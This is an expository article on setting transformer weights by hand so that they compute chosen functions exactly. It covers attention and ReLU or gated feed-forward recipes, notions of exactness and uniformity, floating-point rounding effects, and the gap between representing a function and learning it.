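# Setting transformer weights by hand to compute a chosen function exactly, and the limits of what transformers can represent

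## What a transformer layer computes and what counts as exact

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or single symbols such as bits) and computes a vector at every position. Nearly all large language models are transformers. The architecture fixes the form of the calculation, and the weights, a long list of numbers, determine which function a particular transformer computes. Engineers normally find the weights by training, which means starting from random values and adjusting them little by little to reduce the network's error on examples. But a person can also try to choose the weights by hand so that the network computes a given function on token sequences, such as whether more than half of the bits in a sequence are 1.

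Finding one set of weights that computes the function proves that the architecture can represent it, though it doesn't show whether training would find those weights. A failed attempt to set the weights by hand is only weak evidence that the architecture can't represent the function, because the person may have missed weights that work. Proving that it can't requires an argument that covers every possible set of weights.

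Designing a network by hand to compute a chosen function is a much older exercise than the transformer. McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, studied idealised neurons that either fire or stay silent, and one of their two central problems was to find a net that behaves in a specified way. They gave small nets for delay, "or", "and" and "this but not that", and proved that these can be combined into a net for any expression built from the same operations. Their worked example was the illusion that a cold object touched briefly to the skin feels hot. In their net, the "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier and then fell silent. They called this "constructing nervous nets to order", and remarked that any such expression has indefinitely many different nets. The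 same holds for transformers, where reordering a layer's hidden units changes the weights but not the function. The nearest modern counterpart is *The Transformer Cookbook* by Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), a collection of recipes for transformer weights.

### The parts of a transformer

Write the input as $w = w_1 w_2 \cdots w_n$, with each token drawn from a finite alphabet $\Sigma$. The network first turns every token into a vector of $d$ numbers by adding a word embedding, which depends on the token, to a positional encoding, which depends on its place:

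$$\mathbf{x}_i = \mathrm{WE}(w_i) + \mathrm{PE}(i).$$

Without positional encodings or the masking described below, the later steps treat all positions alike, so shuffling the input shuffles the output in the same way. The original transformer used sines and cosines of the position $i$ at various frequencies. Theorists choose encodings to suit the construction, such as $i/n$, $1/i$ or $(-1)^i$.

The vector $\mathbf{x}_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$. Each layer contains two sublayers, attention and a feed-forward layer, and each of them computes something from the stream and adds the result back to it. Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. Three matrices turn each vector into a query, a key and a value,

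$$\mathbf{q}_i = W_Q\mathbf{x}_i,\qquad \mathbf{k}_j = W_K\mathbf{x}_j,\qquad \mathbf{v}_j = W_V\mathbf{x}_j,$$

and the score $s_{ij}$ measures how well the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$. The softmax function converts the scores into positive attention weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} e^{s_{im}}},\qquad \mathbf{a}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j.$$

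Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Practical transformers run several such heads in parallel and add their outputs. Models that generate text also use causal masking, which sets $s_{ij}=-\infty$ for every $j>i$, so no position receives information from tokens after it.

The feed-forward layer then works on each position separately. With $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$ applied to every coordinate, the rest of the layer is

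$$\mathbf{h}_i = \mathbf{x}_i + \mathbf{a}_i,\qquad \mathrm{ff}(\mathbf{h}) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}_1)+\mathbf{b}_2,\qquad \mathbf{x}_i' = \mathbf{h}_i + \mathrm{ff}(\mathbf{h}_i),$$

and $\mathbf{x}_i'$ is the input to the next layer.

After the last layer, a recogniser, which answers yes or no about the whole string, projects the final vector at one position (usually the last) to a single number $z = \mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{x}_n + c$. Yang and colleagues accept the string when $z$ is positive. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023), in their survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, pass $z$ through the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-z})$ and accept when the probability is at least one half. The two rules differ only at $z=0$. A language model instead computes one number for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. The argmax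 is the token with the highest probability.

The question about bits from the opening paragraph, which the literature calls MAJORITY, makes a small complete example. Take $d=2$ and no positional encoding. Embed the bit 1 as $(1,0)$ and the bit 0 as $(-1,0)$. Set $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to zero, so that every score is 0 and every attention weight is $1/n$, and choose the $W_V$ that copies the first coordinate into the second. Set the feed-forward layer to zero. The second coordinate now holds

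$$z = \frac{(\text{number of ones})-(\text{number of zeros})}{n},$$

which is positive exactly when ones are in the majority. The output layer has only to pick out that coordinate.

Many constructions need attention to fetch a value from one chosen position, but softmax gives some weight to every visible position. How much goes to the other positions depends on the score gap, the difference between the highest score and the next highest. If one position leads nine tied positions by a gap of 1, it receives only 23 per cent of the weight. With a gap of 10 it receives 99.96 per cent, and no finite gap brings it to 100. Theorists therefore often substitute hard attention, an idealisation in which only top-scoring positions get any weight. Unique-hard attention puts all the weight on a single position and breaks ties by taking the leftmost (or, in some papers, the rightmost). Average-hard attention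 splits the weight equally among tied top positions. Softmax tends to average-hard attention as the temperature $\tau$ that divides all scores shrinks to zero, and *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to treat the two together. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) points out that, of these variants, only softmax is widely used in practice.

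One component is still missing. Layer normalisation rescales a vector using the mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ of its own coordinates:

$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{g}\odot\frac{\mathbf{x}-\mu\mathbf{1}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+\mathbf{b},\qquad \mu=\frac1d\sum_{c=1}^{d} x_c,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac1d\sum_{c=1}^{d}(x_c-\mu)^2.$$

The vectors $\mathbf{g}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ are weights, $\mathbf{1}$ is the all-ones vector, and $\odot$ is coordinate-wise multiplication. The original definition had $\varepsilon=0$, but every implementation known to Strobl and colleagues uses a small positive value to avoid dividing by zero. A common variant, RMSNorm, divides by the root mean square without subtracting the mean. If $f$ is either sublayer, post-norm transformers compute $\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{x}+f(\mathbf{x}))$, while pre-norm transformers compute $\mathbf{x}+f(\mathrm{LN}(\mathbf{x}))$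 and normalise once more after the last layer. The original transformer was post-norm, but pre-norm is now standard because it trains more stably. Many constructions, including the MAJORITY network above, leave out normalisation, and adding it back can break a construction or make a new one possible.

### What "exact" can mean

A choice of weights realises a function exactly if the network's output equals the function's value on every input in a stated domain. Whether the weights qualify depends on the domain, the arithmetic used, and what counts as the output.

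The most demanding domain is the set of all real-valued inputs. *Adaptivity Under Realizability Constraints* (2026) gives a simple construction that is exact on this domain. All query and key matrices are set to zero, and the matrices of a given feed-forward network are used as value matrices. The transformer then equals that network at every real input and has the same depth. A transformer without normalisation computes a continuous function of its input vectors, so it cannot exactly compute a step that jumps from 0 to 1 on the real line. It can replace the jump with a steep ramp between two neighbouring integers, and the same weights then compute the step exactly when the input is always an integer.

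Token sequences are discrete, and if their length is bounded there are finitely many of them. Exactness is easier to achieve on a finite set, because the network can memorise the answers. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) cites several earlier proofs that transformers can fit any finite collection of input and output sequences. An exact result on a finite set can still be impressive if the network is small, since there are over a million bit strings of length 20, so the claim has to include the network's size.

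All of this assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, whereas computers round, which sometimes helps. In 16-bit half precision, the exponential of $-18$ rounds to zero, so a score gap of 18 makes softmax attention match hard attention exactly. Yang and colleagues list this as one way to repair a construction that softmax would otherwise break. Svete and colleagues prove more generally that any family of average-hard transformers whose number format grows with the logarithm of the input length has a softmax counterpart with identical outputs, provided that a simple procedure can generate the weights for each length.

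Rounding can also break a construction that is correct in exact arithmetic. For example, suppose the MAJORITY network reads 3,000 ones followed by 2,900 zeros on a machine that adds from left to right and keeps its running totals in half precision. The softmax denominator should be 5,900, but it stops growing at 2,048 because $2{,}048+1$ rounds back to 2,048 in this format. Each attention weight is therefore $1/2{,}048$. The sum of the values rises to 1 during the ones and stops there for the same reason, and the zeros then lower it to about $-0.42$, so the network rejects a string it should accept. With 32-bit totals, the problem doesn't arise until about 16.8 million tokens.

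Park and colleagues prove that this kind of stalling limits what floating-point transformers can represent. They study functions for which reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs in the same way. Floating-point transformers can represent all of these functions when the sequence is short, but only some of them when it is long. Real-valued transformers do not have this dependence on length. Rounding also makes sums depend on the order of addition, which Park and colleagues use to build floating-point transformers that detect the order of most of their tokens without positional encoding. Real-valued transformers cannot do this. A proof that transformers can or cannot compute a function in real arithmetic may therefore not hold on a machine.

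A weaker standard requires only that the final decision be right, meaning that $z$ falls on the correct side of zero or the right token gets the highest score, even if the internal numbers are off. This is enough for many purposes, but a fragile network can meet it. The MAJORITY network gives $z=1/n$ when there is one more 1 than 0. At $n=1{,}001$ the sigmoid turns this into a probability of 0.50025. Larger output weights raise the probability, but it still approaches one half as $n$ grows. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) therefore fixes a margin $\xi>0$ and requires $z\ge\xi$ for acceptance and $z\le-\xi$ for rejection, at every length. Strobl and colleagues describe a similar requirement, a cap on the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right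 answer. Any cap below $\log 2$ is equivalent to a fixed positive margin. The MAJORITY network meets neither requirement, although it is correct on every string.

The last type of result guarantees an arbitrarily close approximation. For any tolerance $\delta>0$ there are weights with error below $\delta$, but different tolerances may need different weights, and there may be no weights with zero error. The best-known theorems about the generality of transformers are of this type. Some bound the average error over the inputs, and others bound the error at the worst input. A model that only approximates its target can still make every decision correctly. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) describes a toy language in which every sequence repeats a single symbol. Hand-picked weights bring a model's loss on this language arbitrarily close to zero. The loss never reaches zero, because a softmax output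 always gives the wrong symbols a little probability, but the argmax can still be right every time.

### One set of weights for every length, or one for each

Another advantage of the MAJORITY network is that the same weights work for strings of any length. Kolaitis and Sengupta treat this as the normal case, and compare a transformer to a finite automaton, which has a fixed description and accepts inputs of any size. Svete and colleagues call such a construction fully uniform. Many published constructions are not fully uniform. Some use a positional encoding such as $i/n$, which depends on the total length. Others have weights that change with the length, or a width $d$ that grows with it. Strobl and colleagues rank these as progressively stronger forms of dependence on length, because anyone training such a transformer would have to train a new one for each maximum length.

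If each input length can have its own network, with no further condition, a family of transformers can "decide" an undecidable problem. Suppose we number all Turing machines (the standard abstract model of a computer program) and want to know, given a string of $n$ ones, whether machine $n$ ever halts. No algorithm can answer this for every $n$. For any one length, however, the answer is a single bit, so a transformer with every weight at zero and an output bias of $+1$ or $-1$ gets it right. Together these transformers answer correctly at every length, but nobody could write the whole family down, because no algorithm can compute which bias each length needs.

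Uniformity conditions exclude such cases by requiring an algorithm that produces the weights. In an L-uniform family, a Turing machine must be able to print the network for length $N$ using working memory that grows only as $\log N$. Yang and colleagues set looser conditions. They let positional encodings and numerical precision vary with the input length, let the weights depend on a maximum length $N$ if the author states how fast the number of weights grows, and require that all of these be easy to compute. If one maximum length is fixed for good, as in every deployed model, every language becomes a finite list of strings, as Strobl and colleagues note, and most of the distinctions the theory draws disappear. Dependence on length also matters for exactness. Svete and colleagues had to let the softmax temperature vary with length to match hard attention exactly, and they leave open whether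 a single set of weights could do it.

### Representing a function and learning it

A function is representable if suitable weights exist, and learnable if training finds them. If no weights compute a function exactly, no training method can produce an exact solution. But a representable function may not be learnable. Kövér and colleagues use PARITY, the task of deciding whether a bit string contains an odd number of ones, as their standard example. Transformers with layer normalisation can represent PARITY but fail to learn it in practice, and Strobl and colleagues report that this happens even on strings of 2 to 50 bits. Suitable weights also exist for the toy language of repeated symbols at any vocabulary size, but *Lost in Backpropagation* reports that the language became steadily harder for a model with 106 million parameters outside its embeddings to learn as the vocabulary grew from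 1,024 symbols to 131,072.

There is much more theory about what transformers can represent than about what they can learn through training. In *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026) observe that many papers use handcrafted weights or complexity arguments to settle which tasks transformers can represent, but few examine whether training would find those solutions. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) calls it a wide-open problem to characterise which formal languages transformers can learn by gradient descent, the usual training method.

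## Feed-forward weights that compute functions of a single token

The feed-forward layer is the easiest part of a transformer to set by hand, because it works on one position's vector at a time and its formula is short: $\mathrm{ff}(\mathbf{h}) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b}_1)+\mathbf{b}_2$. Each row of $W_1$ and the matching entry of $\mathbf{b}_1$ define a hidden unit, and $W_2$ contains the coefficients for summing the units' outputs. Computing a function exactly therefore means writing it as a weighted sum of ReLUs. Most of the recipes below come from Yang and colleagues. The recipes leave out the residual connection at first, and any bias not shown is zero.

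### Functions that a ReLU layer computes exactly

Passing a number through unchanged takes two units, because $x=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. A third unit turns this into the maximum or minimum of two numbers, since $\max(x,y)=x+\mathrm{ReLU}(y-x)$ and $\min(x,y)=x-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y)$. As matrices, the three recipes are

$$\text{identity: } W_1=\begin{bmatrix}1\\-1\end{bmatrix},\; W_2=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\end{bmatrix};\qquad \max:\; W_1=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\-1&0\\-1&1\end{bmatrix},\; W_2=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1&1\end{bmatrix};$$

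$$\min:\; W_1=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\-1&0\\1&-1\end{bmatrix},\; W_2=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1&-1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The same idea covers every function of one variable whose graph is an unbroken line made of finitely many straight pieces. Suppose the pieces have slopes $m_1,\dots,m_n$ and the graph bends at $t_2<\dots<t_n$. Then

$$f(x)=c+m_1x+\sum_{k=2}^{n}\Delta_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-t_k),$$

where $\Delta_k=m_k-m_{k-1}$ is the change of slope at $t_k$, and $c$ is the height at which the first piece, extended if necessary, crosses $x=0$. Each ReLU is zero up to its bend and changes the slope by the right amount after it. The layer needs one unit per bend, plus two for the term $m_1x$:

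$$W_1=\begin{bmatrix}-1\\1\\1\\\vdots\\1\end{bmatrix},\quad \mathbf{b}_1=\begin{bmatrix}0\\0\\-t_2\\\vdots\\-t_n\end{bmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{bmatrix}-m_1&m_1&\Delta_2&\cdots&\Delta_n\end{bmatrix},\quad b_2=c.$$

Any Boolean function $\phi$ of $m$ bits also fits in one layer, with one unit for each of the $2^m$ possible inputs. The unit for the input $\xi$ has weight $+1$ wherever $\xi$ has a 1 and $-1$ wherever it has a 0, and its bias is 1 minus the number of ones in $\xi$. On an input $\mathbf{x}$ it computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-D)$, where $D$ is the number of bits in which $\mathbf{x}$ and $\xi$ differ. The result is 1 if they agree everywhere and 0 otherwise. Giving the unit the output weight $\phi(\xi)$ makes the layer a truth table. For the exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 when the bits differ, the weights are

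$$W_1=\begin{bmatrix}-1&-1\\-1&1\\1&-1\\1&1\end{bmatrix},\quad \mathbf{b}_1=\begin{bmatrix}1\\0\\0\\-1\end{bmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{bmatrix}0&1&1&0\end{bmatrix},$$

and the layer gives the right answer on all four inputs:

| $x_1,x_2$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x_1-x_2)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ | $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
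| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Two of the units have output weight zero, so the designer can delete them. That leaves $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)$, the two-unit solution in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a study of how trained networks carry out group operations.

A truth table often uses far more units than necessary. Whether an odd number of $m$ bits are 1 depends only on their sum $s$, and the zigzag $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)+2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)-\cdots$ computes it with $m$ units. For 20 bits, that is 20 units instead of the full table's 1,048,576. But all the bits must be in one position's vector. In the PARITY task, each bit is a separate token, so attention must first bring the information together.

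The conditional "if $p=1$ then $x$, else $y$" takes two units when $p$ is a bit and $x$ and $y$ lie between 0 and 1. The formula is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+p-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(y-p)$, with weights

$$W_1=\begin{bmatrix}1&1&0\\-1&0&1\end{bmatrix},\quad \mathbf{b}_1=\begin{bmatrix}-1\\0\end{bmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{bmatrix}1&1\end{bmatrix}$$

acting on the vector $(p,x,y)$. If $p=1$, the first unit gives $x$ and the second gives zero, because $y-1$ is never positive. If $p=0$, the roles swap. *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers* (2026) has a version for signed values of any known size. For a bit $e$ and $|x|\le C$,

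$$ex=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x-C(1-e)\big)-\mathrm{ReLU}\big(-x-C(1-e)\big).$$

The bound $C$ is necessary because, with fixed weights, a ReLU network's output can change by only a limited amount when $e$ moves from 0 to 1, whereas $ex$ changes by $x$. The paper constructs a transformer that updates estimates of future reward, and the bound comes from a cap on the size of each reward.

All these functions are continuous and piecewise linear, meaning that finitely many flat-sided regions cover the domain and the function is linear plus a constant on each. ReLU networks compute exactly the functions of this type, but functions of several variables may need more than one hidden layer. For example, one hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers. Each hidden unit bends the output by the same amount everywhere along a whole plane, while $\max(x,y,z)$ bends on the plane $x=y$ only where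 $z$ is smaller than both.

*Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues, October 2026) proved that a ReLU network with two hidden layers can compute any continuous piecewise-linear function, whatever the number of variables. In a transformer, these would be two successive feed-forward layers, with the attention between them switched off and a residual stream wide enough to carry the first layer's results to the second. One such function is the maximum of $k$ numbers. Comparing the numbers in pairs takes $\lceil\log_2 k\rceil$ hidden layers, which was conjectured to be the minimum. The conjecture was first disproved for five numbers, in 2026, and a computer search in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* (2026) then found networks with two hidden layers for up to twelve.

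Using fewer layers can require an enormous number of units. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) gives an explicit two-layer design with a formula for its size. For the maximum of ten numbers, the formula gives 56 units in the first hidden layer and about 1.25 trillion in the second. Pairwise comparison takes four layers, none with more than 15 units.

### Steps and products

A ReLU layer is continuous, so it has to replace a step with a ramp. Two units give a ramp of width $\epsilon$:

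$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\epsilon)\Big)=\begin{cases}0 & x\le 0\\ x/\epsilon & 0<x<\epsilon\\ 1 & x\ge\epsilon.\end{cases}$$

The comparison $x>0$ is exact outside the ramp, so $\epsilon=1$ is enough for integers. But attention computes averages, so a transformer usually represents a count as a fraction of the length $n$, and different counts may be only $1/n$ apart. The ramp must then be $1/n$ wide, and the output weights grow in proportion to $n$. Yang and colleagues avoid this by reading $\epsilon$ from the residual stream and dropping the division by $\epsilon$. The layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\epsilon)$, which is 0 for "false" and $\epsilon$ for "true". With $\epsilon=1/n$ in the stream, the same weights work at every length, but later layers must be built to handle a value for "true" that shrinks as the input grows.

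Rounding can remove the problem. In a number format whose smallest positive value is $2^{-p}$, no number falls inside a ramp of that width. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) uses this to build an exact test for $a>0$ from two ReLU units. The difference between their outputs is $2^{-p}$ for every positive $a$, and multiplying it by the largest number in the format gives 1 after rounding.

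Multiplication is impossible for a different reason. Along a line $y=x+c$, the product $xy$ equals $x^2+cx$, which curves everywhere. The output of a ReLU network along any line is a finite chain of straight segments. So no ReLU network, however large, equals $xy$ throughout even a tiny square. It can still be exact on a finite set of values. For $x$ and $y$ in $\{-1,0,1\}$, *A Toy Model of Universality* gives the product with four units:

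$$xy=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+y-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-y-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-y-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x+y-1).$$

A ReLU network can only approximate the product of two numbers over an interval, but the approximation improves with depth. *Classification of Data Generated by Gaussian Mixture Models Using Deep ReLU* (2023) builds on a construction by Yarotsky in which $m$ layers approximate $u^2$ on $[0,1]$ to within $1/4^{m+1}$, so each extra layer cuts the error bound to a quarter. The network joins $2^m+1$ points on the parabola with straight lines. The identity $uv=\left(\frac{u+v}{2}\right)^2-\left(\frac{u-v}{2}\right)^2$ then gives an approximate product from two approximate squares.

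A curved activation function does better in a single layer. GELU, which BERT and GPT use, is $\mathrm{GELU}(z)=z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Near zero it is almost quadratic:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(z)=\frac z2+\frac{z^2}{\sqrt{2\pi}}+R(z),\qquad |R(z)|\le\tfrac16|z|^3.$$

In the combination $\mathrm{GELU}(x+y)-\mathrm{GELU}(x)-\mathrm{GELU}(y)$ the linear terms cancel, and the quadratic terms leave a multiple of $(x+y)^2-x^2-y^2=2xy$. Three units therefore give

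$$\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\,\big(\mathrm{GELU}(x+y)-\mathrm{GELU}(x)-\mathrm{GELU}(y)\big)=xy+\eta,\qquad |\eta|\le\tfrac14(|x|+|y|)^3.$$

This works well only for small inputs. At $x=y=0.1$ the result is 0.00988 instead of 0.01, but at $x=y=1$ it is 0.34 instead of 1. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), which introduced the trick, therefore divides the inputs by a constant $c$ before the layer and multiplies the output by $c^2$ afterwards. The error bound becomes $(|x|+|y|)^3/(4c)$. With $c=10$, the product of 1 and 1 comes out as 0.988. On a real machine $c$ can't be arbitrarily large, because the layer subtracts nearly equal numbers and the scaling then magnifies the rounding error. To multiply $d$ factors, *Approximation Capabilities of Feedforward Neural Networks with GELU Activations* (2025) arranges approximate multipliers in a binary tree with $\lceil\log_2 d\rceil$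 levels.

Gated layers escape the limit because they already contain a multiplication. Many recent language models use them in place of the plain feed-forward layer. They compute

$$W_{\text{down}}\big(g(W_{\text{gate}}\mathbf{h})\odot W_{\text{up}}\mathbf{h}\big),$$

where $g$ is a nonlinearity such as ReLU, GELU or SiLU (defined as $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)=z/(1+e^{-z})$). Two units are enough for an exact product of any two real numbers:

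$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)\,y-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)\,y=xy,\qquad W_{\text{gate}}=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\-1&0\end{bmatrix},\; W_{\text{up}}=\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{bmatrix},\; W_{\text{down}}=\begin{bmatrix}1&-1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The same matrices work for SiLU and GELU, because ReLU, SiLU and GELU all satisfy $g(z)-g(-z)=z$. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (Sah, 2026) uses this identity for SiLU when writing circuits into pretrained models, whose gated layers have no biases. With ReLU, one of the two terms is always zero, so the only rounding error comes from the product.

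*CP-MLPs* (2026) reports that small gated networks fitted to $x_1x_2$ came close to machine precision with two units, for both ReLU and SiLU gates. The target $x_1^2x_2$ was harder. *Divine Benevolence is an x^2* (2026) explains that ReLU-gated layers compute only piecewise quadratic functions. A SiLU unit that matches the cubic term also adds terms of other degrees, which a finite number of units cannot cancel exactly. Two consecutive gated layers can compute $x_1^2x_2$, with the first multiplying $x_1$ by $x_2$ and the second multiplying the result by $x_1$.

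### Putting the pieces together

If the designer wants $f(\mathbf{h})$ alone, without the input that the residual connection adds to it, an enlarged layer $f'$ can subtract that input:

$$W_1'=\begin{bmatrix}W_1\\ I\\ -I\end{bmatrix},\quad \mathbf{b}_1'=\begin{bmatrix}\mathbf{b}_1\\ \mathbf{0}\\ \mathbf{0}\end{bmatrix},\quad W_2'=\begin{bmatrix}W_2&-I&I\end{bmatrix},\quad \mathbf{b}_2'=\mathbf{b}_2.$$

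The extra units contribute $-\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{h})+\mathrm{ReLU}(-\mathbf{h})=-\mathbf{h}$, so $\mathbf{h}+f'(\mathbf{h})=f(\mathbf{h})$. Clearing the whole vector takes $2d$ extra units, or two per coordinate if only some need clearing. GELU and SiLU units also cancel the input exactly, by the identity above. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* passes a number through a GELU layer by adding a large constant and subtracting it afterwards, which takes one unit but is only approximate. The cancellation fails under pre-norm, because the layer receives a normalised copy of $\mathbf{h}$ instead of $\mathbf{h}$ itself.

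Each recipe must also read its inputs from the right coordinates and write its result to the right place, which needs no extra layers. If a matrix $R$ selects the inputs and a matrix $L$ places the outputs, the layer with weights $W_1R$ and $LW_2$ and biases $\mathbf{b}_1$ and $L\mathbf{b}_2$ computes $L\,\mathrm{ff}(R\mathbf{h})$. Multiplying a result by a constant is a special case. Several functions can share one layer if their matrices are placed as diagonal blocks of a larger $W_1$ and $W_2$. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) uses this block structure to evaluate any number of functions in parallel.

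When one function uses the output of another, the designer puts them in successive layers and sets the value matrix of the attention sublayer between them to zero. The simplest approach is to have each layer write only to coordinates that are still zero. Yang and colleagues compare a transformer built this way to a straight-line program, a list of assignments without loops in which each variable is assigned once and can be used in any later line.

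For example, let the stream hold bits $a$ and $b$, numbers $u$ and $v$ between 0 and 1, and two empty coordinates $t$ and $r$. One layer sets $t$ to the exclusive-or of $a$ and $b$, and the next chooses between $u$ and $v$:

$$t\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a),\qquad r\leftarrow\mathrm{ReLU}(u+t-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(v-t).$$

With $a=1$, $b=0$, $u=0.3$ and $v=0.8$, the first layer writes $t=1$ and the second writes $r=0.3$. If $b$ is 1 instead, $t$ stays 0 and $r$ becomes 0.8. The residual connection carries $a$, $b$, $u$ and $v$ unchanged, so the program needs no cancellation. But it needs more width, because each intermediate result occupies a coordinate to the end unless a later layer uses two units to clear it.

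Longer programs may contain steps that are only approximate. An error of $\delta$ in the input of a ReLU layer becomes at most $K\delta$ in its output, where $K$ depends on the weights, and a steep ramp makes $K$ large. But a ReLU layer can also remove errors when the correct value is a whole number. The staircase

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}\Big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-k-\tfrac14)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-k-\tfrac34)\Big)$$

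is flat within $\tfrac14$ of every integer from 0 to $M$ and takes that integer's value there. If an earlier sublayer delivers 3.1 or 2.8 where the program needs 3, these $2M$ units restore the 3 exactly.

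## Attention weights that average, look up and copy between tokens

A position can get information about other tokens only through attention. In each head, the designer uses $W_Q$ and $W_K$ to set the attention weights and $W_V$ to choose what to fetch. Most hand-built heads either spread the weight evenly, which gives an average, or concentrate it on one position, which copies a value. Softmax can average exactly, but it can't put all the weight on one position when several are visible, so copying is harder.

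Many of the recipes below come from the *Cookbook* by Yang and colleagues. The attention scores omit the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which a designer can cancel by multiplying $W_Q$ by $\sqrt{d_k}$.

### Averages and counts

The averaging head works like the one in the MAJORITY network, with $W_Q=W_K=0$, but its value matrix $W_V=I$ averages the whole vector:

$$\mathbf{a}_i=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf{x}_j\quad\text{(no mask)},\qquad \mathbf{a}_i=\frac1i\sum_{j=1}^{i}\mathbf{x}_j\quad\text{(causal mask)}.$$

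If a coordinate is 1 at the positions that have some property and 0 elsewhere, its average is the number of such positions divided by $n$ or $i$. This often works as well as the count itself, because dividing counts by the same number doesn't change how they compare.

A transformer can check that brackets balance, for example, by embedding "(" as $+1$ and ")" as $-1$. A causal averaging head gives $B_i/i$, where $B_i$ is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets so far. The feed-forward layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(-B_i/i)$, which is positive only if too many brackets have closed by position $i$. A second head averages these errors. The string is balanced if, at the last position, both the average error and $B_n/n$ are zero. A nonzero average error can be as small as $1/n^2$, so producing an output of exactly 0 or 1 requires a ramp that narrows as the string gets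 longer.

Averaging can also produce information about position. Suppose the only positional encoding is $(-1)^i$, with positions numbered from 1. A causal averaging head that flips the sign outputs 1, 0, 1/3, 0, 1/5 and so on. Only the first output exceeds 1/3, so two ReLU units, $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c-\tfrac13)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c-\tfrac23)$, turn the output $c$ into a marker that is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. Averaging that marker in the next layer gives $1/i$ at every position $i$. In real arithmetic, this construction is exact under softmax and uses the same parameters at every length.

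### Looking up a position by its number

In an index lookup, position $i$ holds a number $q$, and the head must return the value $v_q$ stored at position $q$. The query must encode $q$ and the key at each position $j$ must encode $j$, so that the score is highest when $j=q$.

The simplest code for position $j$ is the one-hot vector $\mathbf{e}_j$, which has a 1 in coordinate $j$ and zeros elsewhere. If the stream at position $i$ holds $(\mathbf{e}_{q},\mathbf{e}_i,v_i)$, the matrices only select blocks:

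$$W_Q=\begin{bmatrix}I&0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_K=\begin{bmatrix}0&I&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The score is 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else. The drawback is that the codes require a large width, since each has as many coordinates as the maximum length $N$.

Nearly orthogonal vectors work with the same matrices and far fewer coordinates. The designer needs vectors $\mathbf{u}_1,\dots,\mathbf{u}_N$ with $\mathbf{u}_j\cdot\mathbf{u}_j\ge1-\epsilon$ and $|\mathbf{u}_i\cdot\mathbf{u}_j|\le\epsilon$ for $i\neq j$, which gives a gap of at least $1-2\epsilon$. Random vectors will do. If every entry is $+1/\sqrt m$ or $-1/\sqrt m$ with equal chance, and

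$$m=\left\lceil\frac{12k}{\epsilon^2}\ln(2N)\right\rceil,$$

the chance that any pair violates the limit is at most $1/N^k$. For a million positions, with $k=1$ and $\epsilon=\tfrac14$, the formula gives $m=2{,}786$.

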